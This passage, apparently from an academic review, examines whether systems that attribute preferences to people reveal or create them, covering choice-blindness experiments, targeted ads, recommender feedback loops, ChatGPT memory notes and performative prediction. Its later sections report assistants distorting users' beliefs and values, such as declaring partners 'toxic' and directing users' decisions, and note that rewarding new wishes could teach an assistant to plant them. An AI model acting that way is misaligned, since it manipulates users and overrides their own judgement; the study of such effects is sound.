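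Giving reasons seemed to strengthen the effect. Among people who accepted an alteration, those who had explained the altered answer were still about 20 points from their original answer a week later, compared with about 10 points for those who had only read it out. This comparison has the same weakness, because people who had to give reasons also corrected somewhat more of the alterations. When the researchers counted all the altered answers, they found no reliable difference between the two groups. Among people who accepted an alteration, those who talked for longer did not change more. Defending an opinion may plausibly commit a person to it, as theories of mindshaping would predict, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that opinions shifted at all. If so, an assistant that asks Ana *why* free time matters so much to her will influence her more than one that only mentions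 it.

Participants may also have been trying to repeat what they remembered from the tablet. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that soon after the feedback, people may have combined their memories of the original and altered answers. That could explain much of the change within minutes, but it is a less natural explanation for the change after a week. Even after a week, the researchers measured only survey answers, not how people voted, gave money or argued with their families.

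### Swapped AI answers

Developers often train language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Wu tested whether people making these judgements are also subject to choice blindness. Fifty online annotators each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and wrote short justifications for about half of their choices. Four times per person, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice. Annotators missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

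One annotator had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed a rival answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer was a planet. The annotator praised this second answer for giving "specific and accurate information".

Only 21% of the justifications clearly drew on the substituted answer. Another 34.5% described the answer the annotator had really chosen, which means the annotator either overlooked the swap or didn't mention it. A further 35.5% were too vague to match to either answer ("Good response. I like it"). Some annotators may have noticed the swap and not reported it. Wu cites a 2025 study by Grassi and others that measured people's pupils and found signs that they detected swaps they didn't report. Johansson and colleagues had reported that pupils widened when people reported a swap but not when they missed one, so it is still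 disputed how often people really fail to notice.

Wu measured whether annotators noticed the swaps. The annotators never judged the same pair twice, so the experiment provides no evidence that their preferences changed, even briefly. Many may have had little preference to begin with, since the texts were unfamiliar and the annotators agreed with the judgements already in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The experiment does suggest that people are poor at checking a record of their own choices. If Ana's profile stated the opposite of what she had once told the assistant, she might read it and not object.

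### Advertisements that describe their audience

The choice-blindness experiments deceived people about what they had done. An assistant that tells Ana she values free time most is more open, because she can accept or reject that conclusion about herself. This is close to what happens in online advertising when people know that a company picked an advertisement for them based on their browsing, since the advertisement then implies something about who they are.

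Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, ran four experiments on whether people take on preferences attributed to them. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of them. In it, 188 students spent ten minutes on the internet, then all saw the same advertisement for an invented restaurant that served "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that their browsing had triggered the advertisement, told others that it was aimed at people of their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. Students in the browsing group were more likely to say that the advertisement implied they had sophisticated tastes in food, and were more interested in buying a discount coupon for the restaurant. The explanation about age and gender did not make students more interested in the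 coupon.

The experiment comes close to testing whether telling people that they like something changes them more than telling them that it is good. Every student read the same praise of the restaurant, and the groups differed only in whether they took the advertisement as a judgement about themselves, based on what they had done. In another of the experiments, people who thought their browsing had triggered an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product saw themselves as "greener" and were more likely to give to an environmental cause. An ordinary sales pitch might make people want the product, but is less likely to make them give money to a charity.

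The label had to be plausible to have an effect. Advertisements for outdoor products didn't influence people with no interest in outdoor activities. In The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, the researchers explain that people reject a label if it doesn't fit anything they have done. On this evidence, a system can strengthen a leaning someone already has but can't easily create a new one.

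However, people may accept quite a lot as plausible. Petro (2020), in *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, describes interview studies in which people looked at the interests that online platforms had assigned them for advertising. When they found a wrong one, they often tried to work out what they had done to cause it, even if they could not remember anything relevant. In other studies that Petro reviews, feedback changed how people saw themselves whether it came from a person or a computer.

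Petro's own experiment, with 120 participants, tested unflattering advertisements of the kind that sell weight-loss products and wrinkle creams. It found some support for the idea that such advertisements, if they seem personalised, can temporarily change how people see themselves. Petro had proposed that this happens because personalised advertisements make people feel they have an audience, but the results did not support that explanation.

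These experiments also measure something slightly different from preference. A student may feel more sophisticated for an afternoon and still like the same food as before. The coupon and the donation are better evidence because they concern what people would do, but they don't show how long the new self-image lasted.

### Predicted ratings

Some recommender systems show users a prediction of how they will rate an item. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, found that people's own ratings shift toward these predictions, an effect known as *anchoring*. They had published detailed results two years earlier in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*.

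In the first study, 206 people watched the same episode of a television comedy and rated it out of five. Most also saw a made-up rating, presented as a recommender's prediction for them. People who saw a prediction of 4.5 before watching gave the episode 3.48 on average, and people who saw 1.5 gave it 2.78. Those who saw no prediction gave it 3.22. In the second study, researchers raised or lowered a real recommender's predictions by 1.5 points, which produced a gap of about half a point between the two groups' ratings. Unaltered predictions had no detectable effect. In the third study, 61 people rated jokes, and each point of distortion in the prediction moved their ratings by an average of 0.35 points. The effect varied widely between people, and some showed none.

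When the researchers described the recommender as an early version whose predictions were tentative, the gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 points to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that people treat a prediction as evidence about themselves rather than just copying the number, and give it less weight if they doubt the source. An assistant that said it was unsure what Ana wanted would probably influence her less than one that sounded certain.

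However, people may have changed only what they reported and not what they liked. The predictions had about the same effect whether people saw them before or after the episode, and a number seen afterward can't have changed how much anyone enjoyed watching. A later paper by the same group, *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*, describes the effect as a distortion of users' ratings. Another of the group's papers, *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that displaying predictions as graphics instead of numbers reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. It would be odd for the style of the display to matter so much if people's tastes had changed.

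In that case, the ratings are like Ana's choices in the story where they create a misleading record but her preference stays the same. But the 2013 paper also calls the viewers' preferences "constructed". If viewers have no exact opinion of a show until someone asks, they may have only a rough liking that could reasonably be rated 3 or 3.5, and no true rating for the prediction to distort. A better test would be to check whether people who had seen a high prediction were keener to watch another episode a month later, when no predicted rating was shown.

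### Conversations with AI

Recent experiments show that AI assistants can influence people, but the assistants tested did not do this by telling people what they value. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) compared assistants that tailored their advice to the user's circumstances with assistants that did not. Tailored advice changed participants' decisions, and their average rating of how much the AI had influenced them rose from 4.46 to 5.20. They did not trust or like the assistant more, so greater trust or liking probably doesn't explain the effect.

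*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) followed nearly a thousand people who talked to an AI over 28 days. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The researchers assigned participants to different kinds of conversation, and the preference for AI grew more among those who had personal or open-ended conversations than among those who kept to impersonal topics. These preferences changed through experience of using the AI, which does not necessarily mean that participants accepted a description of themselves.

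There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI tells people what they value and researchers check weeks later whether they have come to value it. The older experiments do not show whether the effect would be larger or smaller in conversation. An assistant can repeat its interpretation and support it with examples from the user's own messages, which should make it more plausible than an advertisement. But the user can also dispute the interpretation, and unlike the participants in Lund, she knows that it came from someone else.

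### Weak and settled preferences

People seem to take on an attributed preference most readily when their own is weak. In Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment, participants' confidence averaged 77 out of 100 for the answers they later corrected and 58 for those where they accepted the alteration. They were also more likely to correct extreme opinions than moderate ones. Ana has reasons for wanting each job and a record that supports two readings, so she resembles the people who accepted alterations more than those who corrected them.

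However, a firm opinion isn't the only thing that affects whether people correct a false answer. Participants who did better on a short reasoning test made more corrections, but those who were more involved in politics did not, so memory and attention may also matter. Confidence did not predict how far people's opinions moved afterwards. Researchers also can't randomly assign people strong or weak preferences, so other differences between confident and unconfident people could explain part of the pattern.

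Johansson and colleagues argue that people who accepted a swapped face or a reversed opinion could still have had a real preference beforehand, because the same people chose the same face 93.3% of the time when nobody interfered. If choices that consistent do not reveal preferences, then most of what psychologists and economists measure doesn't either. Political opinions that the software did not alter also barely changed in a week. A preference can therefore be stable as long as nobody misreports it, and still change when somebody does. Even years of consistent behaviour are weak evidence that a user would resist an AI system's wrong interpretation of what they prefer.

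### What uptake implies for the constitutive claim

After an unnoticed swap, participants later picked the face they had been told they chose about 56% of the time, whereas people normally repeat a choice 93% of the time. This gap makes the simplest version of the constitutive view unlikely for choices of this kind. If participants had no definite preference until the experimenter told them which face they had chosen, they should have picked that face again about as reliably as people normally repeat a choice. Something in them still favoured the face they had originally pointed to, even though they no longer knew that they had pointed to it. A realist would expect this if the attribution was a new influence competing with an existing preference. The figures do not refute the constitutive view, since a defender could reply that some participants had secretly noticed the swap, or that the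 attribution only partly settled their preference. A larger or longer-lasting effect could not prove the view either, since a realist can always say that the attribution changed the person.

Strong theories of constructed preference say that a person's own choosing helps constitute what she prefers, so they give less support than they seem to for the claim that an interpreter's judgement does. In the card trick, participants accepted the swapped face because they believed that they had chosen it themselves. When they noticed a swap, they returned to their original choice 82.5% of the time. Those who noticed may have had firmer preferences to begin with, but the figure fits Crispin Wright's view that the person's own judgement is the one that counts. An assistant's description of Ana is openly somebody else's opinion. If she adopts it, these experiments give no reason to think that the assistant's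 judgement made it true, rather than her own acceptance of it or a change that the assistant caused.

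## How recommenders and assistants feed their readings back

Most of the experiments on attributed preferences gave people a false description only once. A system in daily use acts on its reading of a person's preferences, records what the person does next, and revises the reading to match that behavior.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes this loop on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The system takes what each user has watched, liked and shared as evidence and computes an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that serves as its reading of the user's tastes. It uses the embedding to score several million candidate videos and sends the 10 to 20 highest scorers to the user's phone. The user watches each video or swipes past it. A typical feed contains about 400 videos a day, and the user watches about 120 of them for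 five seconds or more. The system then updates the embedding, using these responses as new evidence.

The system learns only about videos it shows, which is the weak point of the loop. If it underrates Maya's interest in cookery, it shows her little cookery, and she has few chances to correct the error.

A system's reading of a user can come to fit her in three ways. *Narrowed exposure* limits what she can choose from, so the record of her choices changes while her tastes stay the same. *Repeated exposure* leads her to like what she keeps seeing. *Stated readings* are descriptions of her that the system shows her, and they change how she understands herself. Recommenders rarely show users the readings, so they work mostly through exposure, while an assistant can work in all three ways.

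### A viewer with no preference

Suppose Sam doesn't care whether he watches documentaries or comedies, and clicks on whatever is recommended. The recommender starts with one recorded click for each genre and recommends each in proportion to its past clicks, so the first recommendation is equally likely to be either. If it is a documentary, Sam clicks on it, and documentaries now have two of the three clicks, so the next recommendation will be a documentary with probability 2/3.

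Mathematicians call this process a *Pólya urn*. An urn holds one black ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

After two recommendations, the probability that Sam has clicked on two documentaries is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the probability of two comedies is the same. That leaves 1/3 for one of each, so all three totals are equally likely. The totals remain equally likely after any number of clicks. After n clicks, any particular order containing k documentaries has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the probability of k documentaries in total is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. After 100 clicks, Sam is as likely to have watched 3 documentaries as 50 or 97.

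The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) proves that each colour's share settles in the long run, and is equally likely to do so anywhere between 0 and 1. Sam therefore has a 40% chance of a record in which one genre gets more than 80% of his clicks. The first few clicks largely determine the result. If 8 of his first 10 are on documentaries, their recorded share, including the two starting clicks, is 9/12, or 75%. One more documentary would raise it to 77%. After 1,000 clicks, one more would move it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

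Nobody could tell from Sam's clicks that this has happened. Suppose a large crowd of viewers choose freely, each with a fixed probability of picking a documentary, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Averaged over the crowd, the probability of any particular sequence of n clicks with k documentaries is again k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. So the click histories of a crowd of Sams are statistically identical to those of a crowd with real and varied tastes, and the recommender would predict both equally well.

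Other rules give different results. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) applies urn models to recommendations and finds that the two shares even out when the system responds less than proportionally to past clicks, while all clicks eventually go to one item when it responds more than proportionally. If the system used the squares of the click counts, for example, Sam's first documentary would raise the chance of another to 4/5 instead of 2/3.

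Recommending genres in proportion to a user's past clicks can also exaggerate a real preference. Suppose Noor accepts every documentary but only half the comedies she is shown, and the system ignores what she skips. If the screen showed equal numbers of each, about two thirds of her clicks would go to documentaries. As the system repeatedly adjusts its recommendations to match her clicks, the share of documentaries tends toward 100%, although she will still watch a comedy now and then. The system would correctly identify her preferred genre but greatly overestimate how strongly she prefers it.

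### What Sam's record is a record of

Suppose Sam's record settles at 80% documentaries. A realist will say that the record misdescribes his taste, because nothing in Sam favours documentaries and the recommender has mimicked a preference, as Johnston's angel mimicked fragility.

An ideal interpreter applying Dennett's test would conclude that Sam is indifferent, because "he accepts anything" predicts all of his clicks once we know what he was offered. The recommender's reading, "he likes documentaries", predicts only most of them.

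Sam's indifference before the recommender started doesn't support the constitutive view, because it didn't leave his preference open. He ranked the two genres equally, and a reading on which he prefers documentaries contradicts that ranking. Even if he had never formed any attitude to the genres, Wright's account would require his own judgement to settle the matter, and he has made none because he doesn't know the reading exists.

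On Curry's view, Sam likes documentaries if liking them only means clicking mostly on them, but not if it means choosing them over comedies.

For mindshaping theorists, little has happened to Sam yet. That could change if the platform sends him a year-end summary that calls him a documentary lover. He might mention it to friends, who give him a book about whales and ask what he thought of the latest film about Antarctica. If he then starts looking for documentaries himself, a record that began by chance will have led to a real preference, shaped more by the summary and his friends than by his years of clicks.

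### When exposure changes the taste

The urn model keeps Sam's tastes fixed, but other models let recommendations change what people think or like. In simulations, *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) found that recommendations pushed opinions toward the extremes and drew more clicks from people whose opinions were already extreme. The recommendations that raised clicks most also tended to move opinions most. Adding some random recommendations reduced these effects. The model assumes that recommendations move opinions, so it shows where such influence would lead but gives no evidence that real users are influenced.

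People may also notice the influence and resist it. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model users who click less once their opinions have drifted too far. The model represents an opinion as a number between −1 and 1, which could stand for a political view or a taste in films. After a click, the new opinion is a weighted average of the user's original opinion, her current one and the recommended content. If she doesn't click, the content is left out of the average. The full model also includes the influence of friends.

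Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and no friends influence Maya. She starts at 0, and the platform always recommends content at 1. Her first click moves her to 0.2, and if she keeps clicking she levels off at about 0.29. If she then ignores two recommendations in a row, she falls back to about 0.04. A *reactive* user lowers her probability of clicking by a fixed factor whenever her opinion is too far from her original one. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her original opinion, this probability eventually falls to zero. The platform can then influence her only through friends who still click. She misses some content she would have enjoyed, but is better off overall if she cares enough about keeping her opinion.

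This result comes from a model with two assumptions that make resistance easier than it may be in practice. The first is that opinions always move back toward their starting point when exposure stops, so no recommendation can change anyone permanently. The second is that the user knows how far her opinions have moved. But Strandberg and colleagues' participants often accepted altered versions of political answers they had given only minutes earlier. Someone whose taste in films had drifted over two years might well believe she had always liked the same things.

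Surveys that Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite find that people choose what to click partly with the algorithm in mind. That helps them resist its influence, but it also makes their clicks less reliable evidence of what they like. If Noor skips a video she would enjoy because she doesn't want fifty more like it, the recommender may treat the skip as a sign that she dislikes the subject.

### A campaign against late-night viewing

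Luo and colleagues' field experiment shows that a brief change in what people see can affect their behaviour for weeks. The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022, and the study came out in June 2026. The platform had asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, it raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with a control group of 100,000 who had the ordinary ranking. About 18% of the users with the raised ranking received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

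The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. That week, the campaign group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign, although the platform had given each user at most one boosted video.

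The recommendations also changed. Over those eight weeks, games made up a 3.9% larger share of the campaign group's feeds than of the control group's, and videos about books made up a 2.4% smaller share. These shifts were small, since games rose only from about 3.9% of the feed to 4.1%. Categories that had often appeared in the feeds of celebrity fans before the campaign tended to gain the most.

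Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and related entertainment. The reminders let those users show that interest, and the system kept recommending such content after the campaign ended. On this account, the recommender detected preferences that people already had.

Luo and colleagues also consider whether the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrity content. To test this, they separated what the system recommended from how often users watched what it recommended. Recommendations shifted toward categories related to celebrities, but users became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. They think this fits a system that had become better at matching videos to people. They can't entirely rule out that the celebrities made users like the platform more in general,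 but live-stream viewing, which the campaign did not cover, did not increase.

The random assignment is strong evidence that the campaign changed what people did, but the claim that it revealed existing tastes is less secure. Luo and colleagues' framework gives each user a fixed latent preference, which the system estimates well or badly, so it can't represent a taste that grew while people watched. Someone who saw more games for two months might have come to like games more, and the viewing data would look much the same as if they had liked them all along. The system also uses the time of day to rank videos, so the mix may have shifted partly because people were watching later at night.

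Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among users who already saw a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system would have had some but not conclusive evidence of their interest. The estimates roughly fit this prediction, but the differences between the groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

All of these measurements concern viewing. Nobody asked the users whether their attitudes had changed or whether they were glad to be awake, and the viewing record may be the same for someone who enjoys games at 3 a.m. and someone who wishes she could put the phone down.

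### What assistants store

An assistant with a memory can carry a reading from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT stores short notes about a user and draws on them later. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the histories of 80 users, who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it for research. The histories contained 2,050 stored notes. A language model classified 52% of the notes as describing the user's state of mind. It classified 73% of those, or nearly two in five of all the notes, as recording a desire, a category that included preferences, wishes and goals.

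Users had asked for very few of these notes. Only 4% followed a message with words such as "remember" or "save", although the search would have missed requests worded differently. A larger analysis, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), found that users had asked for 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates. At the time, OpenAI told users on its help page, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers." Users can read and delete the notes, which gives them more control than most recommenders offer. But they have to think to check them, and Wu's annotators were poor at noticing when a record of their own choices was wrong.

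Most notes seem faithful to what people wrote. A language model classified 77% as directly stating or paraphrasing something in the user's history, and another 14% as following logically from it. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%, though some of those may have come from uploaded files it didn't have access to. In one weakly supported case, a user asked, "Give me bands like Nirvana," and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." This is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else.

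Dash and colleagues also measured what share of the words in a note came from the user. On average, 47% appeared in the message that triggered the note and 63% in the user's messages from the same conversation. The share rose to 84% only when they included earlier notes and the rest of the history. They suggest that earlier notes may influence later ones. A longer text is also likely to contain more of a note's words, which could explain part of the rise. Either way, the 84% figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because it counts words found in earlier notes, which may themselves be wrong. If ChatGPT wrongly stored that a user likes Nirvana, and later stored that she likes 1990s rock bands such as Nirvana, the second note would appear partly grounded in her history.

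Suppose this happens to Maya, who wanted the bands for her brother's birthday. When she asks for music to run to, the assistant suggests grunge. She accepts because she has no strong preference, and the assistant takes her acceptance as further evidence. So far, this is the same kind of narrowed exposure that produced Sam's record. If the assistant adds, "Since you love Nirvana, you'll enjoy this," it has also stated its reading, which gives Maya a chance to correct it that a silent note would not. Neither study of ChatGPT's memory tested whether the notes changed what users liked.

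### Asking users what they want

An assistant can avoid some mistakes by asking users what they prefer. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models find out unstated preferences by asking questions. Another language model played the user, with a fixed list of preferences it would reveal only when asked. Depending on the task, the assistants succeeded between 32% and 98% of the time.

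In one example, the simulated user wants restaurants in Mumbai, and the only preference on its list is to avoid spicy food. When one assistant asks which region's cooking the user is curious about, the user says it would love to try dishes from Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai. The user's preferences were supposed to be fixed, but the model playing the user produced a new one in response to the question. The assistant then asks about dishes from Maharashtra and local festivals, and doesn't learn that the user avoids spicy food until its fifth question.

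Questions also fail when people don't yet know what they want. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who asks for a personal essay with a "unique tone" but can't say what tone she means. She finds one draft too emotional and the next too distant, and only then realises that she wants something restrained but revealing. The paper's method trains language models to help with requests like this by offering options as well as asking questions.

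The training uses a simulated user with a hidden tree of intents that run from general to specific. A language model builds each tree from an existing story, article or drawing. It lists the requirements the work meets, makes them gradually more abstract, and arranges them in order. A tree might start with "includes an animal", which leads to "includes a pet", which branches into "includes a cat" and "takes place indoors". At first the simulated user knows only the most general intents. It can't ask for anything it hasn't discovered, and it can discover an intent only after discovering the one above it.

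Suppose the simulated user asks for a poem with an animal in it. Asking "What kind of animal?" doesn't help, because the user doesn't know. If the assistant writes about a dog, the user discovers that it wants the animal to be a pet, though it can say only that another kind of pet might be better. A draft about a cat asleep on a sofa would then reveal both "cat" and "indoors". Options that come close without matching also help, by adding to a running score. When the score passes a random threshold, a hidden intent moves from undiscovered to emerging, or from emerging to discovered.

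After each answer, the assistant receives a reward:

- the number of intents the user has newly discovered, minus a penalty of at most 1 for excessive length.

The poem about the cat would earn 2 points if it was short enough. Kim and colleagues used these rewards to train two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. On creative writing, Qwen's discovery score rose from 35.2 to 45.2. The untrained model scored 39.0 when instructed to help users discover their intents. Llama did not improve on technical writing, where articles follow conventions that leave less room for exploration.

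They also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the instructed one. With about 25 people in each group, the gap between 84% and 80% amounts to one person. People who used the trained model also tended to finish sooner and be happier with their writing.

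### Whether the intent was there all along

In the simulation, the tree of intents is complete before the conversation begins, and the assistant gets no reward for persuading the user to want a dog if the tree contains a cat. Kim and colleagues use "unformed" to mean intents that the user is not yet aware of and can't express. But the simulated user is already disposed to recognise the cat as what it wants, and an ideal interpreter who knew its dispositions could identify that preference before the first message. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model "discovery rather than construction", and that real users may have no initial direction, which would give an assistant more influence over what they come to want.

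A practical reason for this choice is that rewarding discovery in training requires a correct answer, which a user without settled preferences can't provide. Rewarding every new wish, whatever its source, would teach the assistant to plant wishes. Kim and colleagues' reward avoids this during training, but it can't guarantee that the model will only uncover existing preferences when it talks to real people.

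Suppose Maya wants a poem about a pet and would be equally happy with a cat or a dog. The trained model offers a dog, and she says, "Yes, a dog is perfect." She now wants a dog and would be annoyed if the next draft had a cat, much as Dennett's customer came to want a particular number of baked beans. Someone who had wanted a dog all along might have given the same answer.

Kim and colleagues checked their assumption that people keep the intents they discover. Only 4 of the 75 participants clearly reversed a preference, for example by asking for free verse and then for rhyme. Participants' preferences were therefore mostly stable during a conversation of about 15 minutes, but they may not have existed beforehand, because someone who accepts the first good suggestion and sticks with it will not reverse either.

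The participants' own impressions don't settle the question either. One said that the trained model "knew my needs", and another that it had anticipated what they were thinking. Someone who used the instructed model said its options triggered "thoughts and ideas of my own". The first two comments sound as if the model discovered an existing preference, and the third as if it helped form a new one. But all three people had read suggestions and liked some of them, and a suggestion that suits us can easily feel like something we were about to think of ourselves.

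Which description is right may not matter much for a poem. Maya gets a poem she likes and loses nothing by not having a cat. When Ana asks which job to take, the same method could lead her to a detailed and stable preference for the studio. She would have more to lose if a different set of options would have led her just as easily to the hospital.

### How often assistants describe their users

Nobody seems to have counted how often assistants tell real users what they want or value. The closest figure comes from simulated conversations. For *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) generated 23,400 English conversations in or shortly before November 2026, with language models playing both the user and the assistant. They mainly studied what leads users to treat an assistant as if it had a mind, but they also found that the assistant attributed mental states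 to the user in 74.7% of its messages.

That figure covers far more than preferences. A message counted if it described the user as feeling, knowing, planning or wanting something, so "You sound worried" counted as well as "You value your free time most." The coding guide's examples include "It sounds like you have a great plan already." The opening messages also came from a collection that tests whether assistants encourage intimacy or dependence. Half of them were requests for personal guidance, which drew such remarks much more often. The rate would probably be lower in everyday use, where more of the requests are for recipes and computer code.

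Assistants told to put the user's comfort first and go along with whatever the user said attributed mental states to the user 11.1 percentage points more often than neutral assistants. Those told to promote the user's independence also did so more often than neutral ones, by 6.1 points, so describing someone's state of mind is not just a form of flattery. Yan and colleagues did not measure whether the simulated users accepted these descriptions, and acceptance by a language model would be weak evidence about people.

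The best evidence from real conversations comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, lead her to make value judgements that were not really her own, or lead her to act against her values. Even the most common kind of severe case, which concerned beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. All three problems were more common when people discussed relationships or their way of life.

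In some of these conversations, the assistant declared a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to her. This differs slightly from attributing a preference to her. An assistant that says "You should leave him" is making the judgement for her. She may find it harder to resist a statement like "You care more about your independence than about him", which presents the judgement as one she has already made. Sharma and colleagues do not report how often assistants made statements of this second kind.

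Their definition also assumes that people have values that an assistant can lead them away from. The researchers hold that each person must discover these values for themselves, which leaves open the same question about unsettled preferences as Kim and colleagues' hidden tree. They also analysed each conversation separately, so they could not see whether an assistant had repeated the same description of a user for months.

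Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of these distortions, so approval is a poor sign that an assistant has respected what someone values. Regret may be a better sign. Some people who sent personal messages the assistant had written for them later told it things like "it wasn't me", because they still had their own sense of what they wanted to say. Someone whose values had shifted to match the assistant's would have no such regret, so counting regrets would miss the people it had influenced most.

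## How to tell a correct reading from one that made itself true

A forecaster can check a rain forecast by waiting until tomorrow, because the forecast has no effect on the rain. A developer learns much less by waiting when the system has already stated or acted on its reading of a user. If she has taken on the assistant's description of her, she has no reason to complain about it, and her later choices will fit it whether or not it was correct to begin with.

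Suppose we measure how much someone prefers free time to security by the share of evenly matched pairs of jobs in which she would take the one with more free time. Her *unread preference* is the share she would show if the system had never given her its reading or acted on it. A simple rule for the effect of the reading is:

- later preference = (1 − b) × unread preference + b × reading

Here b is uptake, which is 0 if the reading has no effect on Ana and 1 if she adopts it completely. If Ana's unread preference is 0.3, the assistant's reading is 0.7 and her uptake is 0.8, her later preference is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62. The reading was wrong by 0.40, but a developer who compares it with her later behaviour finds an error of only 0.08. If the developer has only thirty of her choices, chance alone will typically move the observed share by about 0.09, so the reading will seem accurate.

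Under this rule, the visible error is 1 − b times the original error. A visible error of 0.08 could therefore come from an accurate reading of someone who ignored it or an inaccurate reading of someone who believed it. A contrary user has negative uptake (b < 0), which makes mistakes look bigger. If b were −0.5, Ana's later preference would be 0.10 and the visible error would be 0.60.

Designers of recommender systems usually assume this problem does not arise. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* that companies treat the ratings people give after watching or buying something as independent of the predictions they saw beforehand. The companies then use these ratings to grade the old predictions and train the next ones.

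In medicine, this mistake can lead to deaths. If a model predicts that a patient will die and her doctors therefore choose palliative over curative care, she may die because of that choice. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) identifies which models harm patients this way but still distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients after doctors start using them. It adds that it can be a good sign when a model gets worse at distinguishing them, presumably because doctors have helped some of the patients it flagged.

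### Two readings that both come true

Under the uptake rule, accuracy might still work as a test. As long as b is below 1, only a correct reading matches the later preference exactly, so with enough data we could eventually identify the incorrect ones. But this assumes that people respond smoothly to readings, and many systems act on cut-offs.

Suppose the assistant shows Ana mostly jobs with short weeks if its reading of her preference is 0.5 or more, and mostly permanent jobs if it is lower. Living with these lists changes her preference, to 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. If the assistant starts with a reading of 0.7, it later corrects this to 0.8, and if it starts at 0.4, it corrects this to 0.2. In both cases, its reading is exactly right from then on.

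Both 0.2 and 0.8 confirm themselves, so we can't use accuracy to choose between them. The outcome depends on whether the first guess was above or below 0.5, so the difference between a first guess of 0.49 and one of 0.51 could decide what kind of job Ana looks for. Her unread preference doesn't affect the result, whether it was 0.3 or 0.9.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict, which they call *performative*. Their central idea is that each model produces its own population, made up of people as they will be once the model is in use. Write L(θ, θ′) for the average error of model θ′ on the population that model θ produces. They then define two standards:

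- θ is *performatively stable* if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ, θ′) for every alternative θ′. No other model would do better on the people θ has produced.
- θ is *performatively optimal* if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ′, θ′) for every alternative θ′. No other model would do better on the people it would itself produce.

A developer reaches stability by retraining a model on new data until the model stops changing. Like Wright's provisional equations, this standard compares a reading with the person as they are once they have been read.

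Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a biased coin, and their formulas also apply to viewers. Suppose half of a service's viewers would choose a documentary 70% of the time if left alone, and the other half 30%. Each prediction moves its group further from 50%, by a fifth of the predicted distance from 50%. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which is exactly right because a predicted distance of 25 points adds 5 points to the original 20. The optimal model predicts about 83% and 17%, and the true figures become about 77% and 23%. It exaggerates, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because exaggerating makes viewers more extreme and so easier to predict.

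Neither model gives the original 70% and 30%. In Ana's threshold case, 0.2 and 0.8 are both stable and both optimal. If high readings led to 0.6 instead of 0.8, then 0.2 and 0.6 would both be stable but only 0.2 would be optimal, since someone who picks one kind of job 80% of the time is easier to predict than someone who picks it 60% of the time. Being easier to predict is no reason to think 0.2 is closer to what she preferred before. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework compares models in use with one another and has no case in which nobody uses a model, so it cannot define the effect of using a model rather than none.

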